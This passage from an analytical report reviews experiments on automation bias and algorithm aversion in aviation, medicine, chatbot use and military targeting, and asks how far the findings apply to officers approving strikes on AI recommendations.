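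These figures don't predict how often a commander would misuse force. The participants kept the money and hurt nobody they could identify, while an officer normally gains nothing personally from a strike and may have to explain it to lawyers and superiors. Lying about a die roll is also plainly dishonest, whereas an attack may be lawful and necessary. But armies reward results, and a commander under pressure could ask for more targets per day without telling anyone to accept weaker evidence. Software could meet that demand by lowering the threshold for evidence, which might have the same effect as an order the commander would have been ashamed to give.

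The shock experiments suggest that how vague the instruction is matters more than whether a machine carries it out. People who had to tell the robot "shock" or "no shock" each time ordered no more shocks than when they instructed a person. A test closer to military use would have participants set a dial between earning money and sparing the victim, then compare the resulting number of shocks with the number they order one at a time.

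Commanders also give broad goals to human subordinates, often for good reason, since the person on the spot may know more. But a subordinate can object or ask what the commander means. Software that only maximises a score won't do either unless its designers build in a check.

### Responsibility and blame

Whether the operator really is less responsible depends on the facts of the case. Philosophers commonly hold a person responsible only if their action contributed to the harm and they understood enough about the situation. By this standard, an officer who could have opened the video and seen a school bus is more responsible than one whose screen had no video, even if both felt equally detached. A commander who set a reckless threshold months earlier may be more responsible than either. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two broad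 responses to the problem, which are to reconsider who or what can be a moral agent and to rethink what responsibility means.

Operators can be blamed for an automated system's failures even when they had limited knowledge or control. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a surprised crew to fly the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had shaped both the situation and the pilots' skills.

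These case studies show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does. Experiments on blame give mixed results. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) cite one study in which people held an autonomous car less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it. They also describe an experiment about a drone strike that could stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an artificial agent about equally for either decision.

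If operators expect the same reaction, they have a reason to approve doubtful strikes, because calling one off may look like the worse failure. But the participants were judging a story, and a real inquiry into a child's death might judge the pilot differently.

The way designers present a machine may also affect how much blame its operator accepts. In Gall and Stanton's own experiment, 31 people guided aircraft to safety with advice from an AI teammate that held a higher, equal or lower military rank. They accepted more blame for failures when the teammate was lower-ranked and looked human. This partly supports Cummings's worry about computers that seem to have authority, though the participants were Facebook volunteers playing a simple game. It also complicates her worry about treating computers as agents, because a human appearance made people accept more blame.

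## Why do people over-rely on automated advice?

Students, airline pilots and doctors have all followed wrong automated advice when the evidence against it was in plain view. Most of this research comes from aviation and medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer. Operators who expect blame for a bad decision do, however, have a reason to check the software's recommendations.

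### The cockpit experiments

Psychologists began to study automation bias in the 1990s, as computers took over much of the monitoring in airliners. In the best-known experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students flew a simple simulator with or without a computer's help. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

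Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong.

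Over 100 events, the aid gave correct advice on 88, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one of them followed no wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

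The aid still improved the students' overall performance, with aided students responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the rest. According to the published paper's abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which matches the results for the events where the aid failed but not the total. The total also counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable for button presses in a simulator but not for a decision to fire.

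The students who followed the aid guessed, on average, that it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy can't explain their over-reliance. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, although they answered afterwards and may have been explaining their own mistakes. In a second experiment, with 144 students, adding a co-pilot to watch the same screen did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

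Students taking part for course credit have little reason to try hard, so the researchers also tested professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated routes that included automation failures. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one such failure, a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire after the flight, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

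Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer who approves a bad strike might likewise report in good faith that he had checked the video and seen a weapon, so investigators need the system's logs as well as his account.

Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors, although Skitka's team had found that it helped students. Mosier and colleagues noticed afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful people tend both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

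### Where the attention goes

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, and the automated task usually goes well unwatched, so the person attends to the tasks that would suffer immediately if neglected. This habit grows stronger the longer the automation runs without trouble. It does no harm while the automation works, but when the automation fails, the person hasn't looked at the information that would reveal the failure. People who do notice a failure watch the automation more closely again, at least for a while.

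This account explains how the students could think the aid mediocre and still miss the events it missed. They only had to be looking at the joystick task, without deciding each time that the aid was trustworthy. One result fits less well. Students with the aid did no better on the joystick task than students without it, and found the work just as hard, so any attention the aid freed produced no measurable benefit there.

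A commission error can happen in at least three ways. Suppose a pilot gets a false fire warning while the engine temperature gauge shows a normal reading. He may never look at the gauge, look at it without taking in the reading, or notice the normal reading and decide that the gauge must be wrong. Inattention explains the first two better than the third, which is a mistake in weighing evidence.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* makes a similar distinction on ethical grounds. Automation bias is weak when a user follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong when the user knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway. Weak bias resembles complacency and may amount to negligence. The two kinds also need different remedies. Moving the gauge to the middle of the screen might help a pilot who never looked at it, but not one who looked and dismissed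 the reading. Researchers who record only the final decision can't tell which kind of bias occurred.

Outside the laboratory, a lapse of attention can be fatal. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict her path. The backup driver was there to take over in such a case, but she had been looking at her phone during the trip. According to RMIT University Vietnam's *Living safely with AI*, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

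The driver was in a similar position to an operator on the loop. Long stretches in which the car needed no help may have made her complacent. One crash isn't enough to establish this, because people also look at their phones in cars that don't drive themselves.

### What makes people check less

A review by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make people more likely to over-rely on automated advice, while experience and confidence in their own judgement make them less likely to. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2017) found that people also over-rely on automation when they have only one task, if the advice is hard enough to check. A nurse can compare a recommended dose with the label on a bottle in seconds, but checking whether the drug suits the patient may mean reading years of notes.

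People also check a system less when it is nearly always right, because they get little practice at finding errors and have little reason to expect them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been right, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. It also reports that they are most inclined to accept the system's guidance when it says a case is normal.

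*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 newer experiments with 19,774 participants. It confirmed that workload and the difficulty of checking are important, but found that confidence didn't reliably protect people from over-relying on automated advice. Relevant professional experience was the most consistent protection, though even experts made errors. In one experiment that bears directly on abstraction layers, people choosing job candidates checked the underlying information less when a dashboard showed it in highly aggregated form. Their decisions didn't get worse, so less checking doesn't always mean more mistakes.

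Explanations often fail to help. In several of the experiments, people trusted an AI system more when it explained its recommendation but were no better at noticing its errors. Complicated explanations could also add mental work. When radiologists read mammograms, a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI improved their accuracy when its suggestion was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the others.

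Prior beliefs also affect whether people follow automated advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts with help from an algorithm. They were more inclined to follow a low score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. This is confirmation bias, since people used the algorithm to support what they already suspected. Two other studies in their review found no automation bias and suggested that confirmation bias was more important. An officer who already believes that a neighbourhood is full of fighters may accept an algorithm's label there and question the same label elsewhere, which simple deference to machines wouldn't explain.

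### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer to test over-reliance on a chatbot. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is five cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 could also consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

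| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the mistake anyway. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it had no effect when people didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did.

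On these figures, access to the chatbot would improve overall accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time. But people with access were more confident (77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Overconfidence could do more damage in work where people who are unsure would ask a colleague.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Shaw and Nave expected this to increase reliance on the chatbot. The time limit lowered accuracy, but people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67.4%) than without it (80.3%), though Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure affected the two kinds of answer differently.

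Other experiments have found that haste increases reliance. Romeo and Conti describe one in which people first looked at a problem alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final answer, and a longer first look made them trust their own judgement more. The experiments' designs may explain the conflicting results. Shaw and Nave's participants had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking the chatbot and reading its reply, so time pressure made it harder to get advice as well as to check it. In the experiment Romeo and Conti describe, everyone received the advice, and haste mainly reduced the time available to question it. Targeting software that shows recommendations unprompted is closer to that experiment.

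In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of their 450 participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed more than half of them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because participants received both or neither. It does show that people over-rely considerably less when they have reason to care about the answer and can discover their mistakes.

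### Doctors and diagnostic software

Doctors have more training and more at stake than people solving puzzles online. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) identifies a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of over-reliance among doctors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

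| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the automated suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Romeo and Conti note that less experienced radiologists were more likely to accept a rating that was too high, while errors from ratings that were too low were similar in all groups. Experience may therefore help people resist false alarms more than it helps them notice what a system has missed.

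The table overstates the harm from bad suggestions. It compares images that had good suggestions with images that had bad ones, so the gap includes any benefit from the good ones. Also, no real AI system produced the ratings, and the researchers chose the errors. In a hospital, users who learned the results of later tests might soon stop trusting a system that was wrong on 30% of images.

Another experiment that Romeo and Conti review had similar results. In it, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with and without an automated diagnosis. Wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among doctors specialising in cardiology and from about 86% to 27% among the others.

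Errors seem to get through less often in ordinary practice than in experiments. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of heart rhythm. Clinicians corrected most of the errors, perhaps because they had more time and the patient in front of them. They still accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment, which can cause serious bleeding.

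Romeo and Conti report a 2025 experiment in which false alarms from AI affected radiologists' diagnoses of brain aneurysms, though the most experienced radiologists were still the most accurate. In a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026), physicians over-relied on a large language model when it was wrong.

Long use of an aid may also weaken the skill needed to check it. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera, suggesting that repeated reliance on AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. Unlike automation bias, this loss of skill affects cases where the aid is absent. But it also makes the aid's errors harder to spot, so the two problems can reinforce each other.

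### When not checking makes sense

Nobody can check everything, and sometimes a person is right to accept advice without looking further. Checking pays if

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

This assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks sometimes miss it, the left side must also be multiplied by the chance that a check finds it.

Suppose a clerk reviews parcel addresses that software has filled in. A check takes two minutes, and recovering a misdirected parcel takes 100. If 10% of the addresses are wrong, skipping a check adds an average of 10 minutes of recovery work, so the clerk should check. If only 1% are wrong, it adds an average of one minute, so skipping the check saves time. A clerk who stops checking after the software improves has responded sensibly, though an observer might call it complacency.

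But less checking can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong. If its users catch 90 of those 100 errors, 10 remain. Engineers then reduce the error rate to 1%, leaving 10 errors to catch. If the users now check less and catch only 20% of them, eight remain. The software makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through has fallen by only a fifth. If the users had still caught 90% of the errors, only one would have remained. Checking less saves the users a lot of work, which may be worthwhile, but an official who knew only the software's new error rate would expect far fewer accidents than actually happen.

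To apply the rule, users also need to know the chance of error in the case at hand, which can differ greatly from the average. Software that is right 99% of the time overall may be right only 70% of the time in fog. It would be sensible to check its advice in fog and trust it in clear weather, but users can do this only if they know that fog makes it less accurate.

Whether a decision not to check is reasonable also depends on who bears the loss. The clerk's calculation works if the clerk, or the firm, pays for the misdirected parcel. A tired doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis saves her own time, but the patient takes the unnecessary drug. For an officer approving a strike, checking takes time and may let the target escape or fire first, while much of the loss from a mistake falls on people he will never meet. A 1% chance of hitting a bus full of children would justify a long delay in most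 circumstances, but an officer who counts only what he and his unit stand to lose may check far less than he would if he gave the victims' lives full weight.

Skitka's students in the early experiments may also have been rational not to make the effort. They could have checked the aid with a glance at the gauges, but they lost almost nothing by being wrong. That explanation doesn't work for the pilots, who did not take the course they later described as safer.

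### When people reject good advice

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is also well documented. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes. A single failure tends to affect trust more than a long run of successes, and early failures can be especially damaging. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's weaknesses before its strengths made fewer errors from over-reliance but underestimated what it could do.

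These findings suggest how the same system could produce both errors. A user who rarely checks the system will rarely find a mistake and may come to rely on it more, while one who checks often and catches an obvious blunder may start ignoring its advice. Both are drawing on experience, but neither knows accurately how often the system is right.

People's stated views of algorithms can also differ from their behavior. In a 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but they relied on it anyway. Students in Skitka's experiment also underrated the aid they were following. Surveys in which professionals, including soldiers, say they distrust AI are therefore weak evidence that they will reject its advice at work.

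Knowledge of AI seems to affect reliance on it unevenly. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) found that people who knew very little about AI tended towards aversion, those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the most knowledgeable had the best-balanced reliance. If this holds generally, a short introductory course could turn sceptics into over-confident users.

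Some people rarely or never ask for advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy was about the same as without it. This protected them from a bad chatbot but also meant they missed the benefit of a good one.

### How far this applies to targeting

Several conditions that encourage over-reliance are common in targeting. Staff may watch several feeds at once on long shifts. The software may usually seem right, and checking one of its labels may mean requesting another sensor or opening records in a different system. In targeting, as in medicine, the system can also fail without warning, and evidence from medicine suggests that people are particularly poor at noticing what a machine has left out.

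Feedback is a major difference between targeting and fields such as aviation and medicine. A pilot soon learns whether an engine was on fire, and a radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a lump was cancer. A targeting officer may never find out who was in a building, especially if analysts assess the strike with the same assumptions that led to it. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they learned immediately whether each answer was right, but few targeting staff can expect that. Poor feedback should make over-reliance harder to correct, though it could also preserve unjustified distrust, because sceptics wouldn't see the system's successes either.

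Targeting also involves an enemy who is trying to deceive the sensors. An army that learns which vehicles a classifier looks for can build decoys or hide its launchers inside civilian lorries, whereas faults in an engine gauge don't adapt to what the pilot trusts. This makes a system's past reliability a poorer guide to its next recommendation. But soldiers who expect deception may be more suspicious than pilots or doctors, and a military lawyer or a second officer may review the decision. Skitka's experiment with two-person crews suggests that a second reviewer may miss the error, though its participants were students who shared a screen and had no separate duty to object.

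The hardest feature of targeting to reproduce in an experiment is the lack of a reliable source to check the software against. Skitka's students knew their gauges were always right and could have avoided every commission error by reading them. An officer who doubts a label may have only an old photograph and an ambiguous phone call to check it against, and could check everything available and still not know whether the software was wrong.

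## Do military personnel over-rely on targeting aids in experiments?

An experiment can show how often people follow a wrong recommendation, because the researchers invent the targets and know which ones are genuine. This is much harder to find out in a war. Until recently, few researchers had run such experiments with soldiers. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal and ethical scholars nevertheless keep repeating that officers will rubber-stamp whatever their software proposes, and that they mostly overlook research on algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky is a law lecturer at the University of Haifa who helped to run one of the experiments.

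The military participants in these experiments mostly deferred less than those scholars expect, and the study that found the most deference included no soldiers. But the experiments used different tasks and measures, and some of the results are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Friend or enemy

Two of the studies used the same task. Participants see a picture of an aircraft and have to say whether it belongs to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they complete ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, in which some of these features are partly or completely hidden. After the participant answers, an adviser offers an opinion, and the participant can keep or change the answer. The researchers randomize whether the adviser is right, whether it is an AI algorithm or a human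 analyst, and whether they describe it as extensively tested or still being tested. In about one round in nine, the participant receives no advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only people in cities. They found that people with a moderate background in AI over-rely on it more than those with very little or a lot.

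The "background" measure combined a short quiz with questions about how much people had used and heard about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz questions correctly. Most people at the top of the scale had therefore used AI or heard a lot about it, but may not have understood how it works.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. They later tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin of the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026). In May 2025, they gave the task to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

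The researchers looked for errors only in the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as predicted by the researchers' model for rounds in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
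| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice, so it understates how persuasive wrong advice was. The third row excludes those rounds. In both rows, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

The last row probably isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion, though Kahn and colleagues treat it as such. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier rounds in total, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516. They describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but this total suggests that they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the two agreed. They also defined following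 the advice as switching to it, so a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

If so, most of the 44% may be people who were right from the start. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. The 44% figure is poor evidence of how often cadets turned down help they needed, and it can't support the paper's conclusion that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias.

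### What protected the cadets

The difference in how the two groups responded to wrong advice is better established, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that West Point's training may be responsible, since cadets learn about military technology and work with AI in their courses. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from zero to one. But in the researchers' statistical model, people with more background in AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, and neither were people who trusted AI less. The researchers tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey.

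The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. Civilians scored 52%, hardly better than chance when there were only two possible answers. Many of them may not have understood the task or been trying, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. Differences in practice scores did not explain the gap between the groups in the model. However, five practice rounds measure a person's skill only roughly, and they do not measure how much the person cares about the result.

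The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets, in 2022. By the time the cadets took it in 2025, ChatGPT had made AI advice and its mistakes familiar to students. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about AI and the average person's knowledge of AI has probably not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect greater exposure since 2022. The civilians also came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. Repeating the survey with American students today would show how much of the gap remains.

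The cadets were more cautious about AI than the civilians, but not hostile to it. On the claim that AI is more accurate than humans, net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) was plus 26.6 among the civilians and minus 6.9 among the cadets. However, the cadets were more likely to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it.

Cadets were also more likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). The matched civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact percentages. An army would want its personnel to respond to a system's test record, but the description did not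 predict accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers chose at random whether the adviser was right.

The task could detect only commission errors. Participants always answered before they heard from the adviser, and in rounds without advice they could not change their answers, so a lack of advice could not cause them to miss an enemy aircraft. An officer who looks only at what the software flags can make that mistake, so the cadets' low error rate does not show that they would resist both kinds of automation bias.

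### When the evidence has gone

The most striking evidence of overtrust comes from civilians. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates and then with 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick marked enemies and a wavy line marked civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember the missing symbol.

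A robot then agreed or disagreed. It had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and it disagreed at random in half of the 12 trials. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They had also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths too, so never firing wasn't a safe choice.

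| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed. The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so the loss of accuracy over the whole mission was roughly half that shown in the last two rows.

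The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, the undergraduates were no more likely to follow a life-sized humanoid in the room than a projection of it. In the second, people changed their identifications 67.9% of the time with a humanoid on the screen and 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that displayed its answers in a text box, which is closer to real targeting software.

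It is harder to say whether the participants behaved unreasonably. When two advisers disagree about a question with only two answers, one of them must be right, and it makes sense to follow the more reliable one. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. They were also less confident in the answers they gave up than in those they kept. They would have been right to change their minds if the robot had been as good as they believed, but they were wrong to assume that it was good without any evidence.

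Participants had little chance of noticing in 12 trials that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. A participant who is right 70% of the time and a good robot that is right 90% of the time would still disagree on about a third of the pictures if their mistakes were independent. That is about four in 12, compared with the six disagreements that participants actually saw. Participants never found out which answers were correct, so they had no better way to judge the robot than by how often it disagreed with them.

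Participants changed their answer to match the robot's less often when they had first identified the people in the picture as civilians than when they had identified them as enemies. The robot was therefore less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to. This tendency would protect civilians, but the overall rates at which participants changed their answers show that it was far from enough.

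Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Commentators who cite the study as evidence about soldiers go beyond its findings.

### When the target is in view

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024, most of them in their third year, for a task where the evidence stayed on the screen. Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips lasting about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared, and the trainee used a mouse to shoot or hold fire. Under the rules, trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

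In one set of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The labels showed what the software had supposedly recognised, with no instruction for the trainee to fire.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees decided correctly. Optimists about military AI expect correct labels to save civilians, and pessimists expect incorrect ones to kill them. Dobos and colleagues point out that both groups assume soldiers will take notice of the AI. These trainees seem to have relied on their own eyes instead.

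In the first set of clips, trainees' accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger carried. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, as their format suggests, they imply that trainees viewing the clearer footage were right about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% when the stranger had a camera, so they would have shot the person with the camera more often than not. Accurate labels could have prevented many of those errors, but the results give no sign that they did. In the second set, trainees were right about 95% of the time by the same calculation, which left little room for correct labels to help.

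The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the clearer footage from the first set, for example, correct labels could have raised or lowered a 50% chance of being right by about ten percentage points without producing a significant result. The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and think this may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. They also suggest that people trust their own senses out of lifelong habit.

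Ignoring the labels was reasonable in this experiment because some were deliberately false. If a system recognised cameras better than a gunner could, ignoring its labels would lead to avoidable mistakes.

### Advice from a person or from a machine

The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Shereshevsky published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and tested its effect on decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

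The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* gave reasons for expecting either outcome. Officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limitations and about who would answer for a mistake.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was greatest when the strike threatened a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns against relying too heavily on a single study. His account gives no approval rates, so it does not show whether the preference for human analysts was large enough to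 matter in practice.

This is good evidence against the claim that officers trust a recommendation more because a computer made it. It is weaker evidence against over-reliance. In an invented example, 50 of 100 proposed strikes are sound, and officers approve 80 of the 100 when analysts propose them and 70 when software does. They are warier of the software, yet they approve at least 20 unsound strikes on its advice. The comparison shows which source officers prefer, but whether they rely too much on either depends on how many of the proposals were sound. For the same reason, the preference for human analysts counts as algorithm aversion only if the software is at least as good as the analysts.

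The effect of the added detail is also open to interpretation. The researchers say their "explainable AI" features encourage more thoughtful evaluation, and an officer who can see the intelligence behind a target is better able to question it. But if the features mainly raised approval of the AI's targets, some of the extra approvals may have been mistakes, since explanations can increase trust in an AI system without making its errors easier to notice.

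West Point cadets showed no such preference for human advice. In the aircraft task, they changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. The source may have mattered less because the cadets were not approving strikes and a wrong answer harmed no one, even in the scenario.

Surveys of attitudes also suggest that military personnel trust AI conditionally. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes an experiment that asked American service members how willing they would be to work with AI-enhanced weapons and other military technology. The experiment varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose and how much oversight it had. Kahn and colleagues summarise this line of research by Paul Lushenko as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative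 views on how it should be used and overseen.

Such surveys are useful for learning what soldiers would want from a new system before accepting it, but not for predicting how they will respond to its advice.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Evidence when deciding | What they knew about the aid's reliability | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Memory of a symbol that had vanished | Robot called itself fallible | Changed 58–67% of identifications when it disagreed |
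| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Picture of an aircraft and a list of features to check | "Extensively tested" or "still being tested" | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 officer trainees | Live-action video | Warned that labels could be wrong | No significant effect of labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | Intelligence on a proposed strike, more detailed in some cases | Whether the information came from people or AI | More approvals for human analysts |

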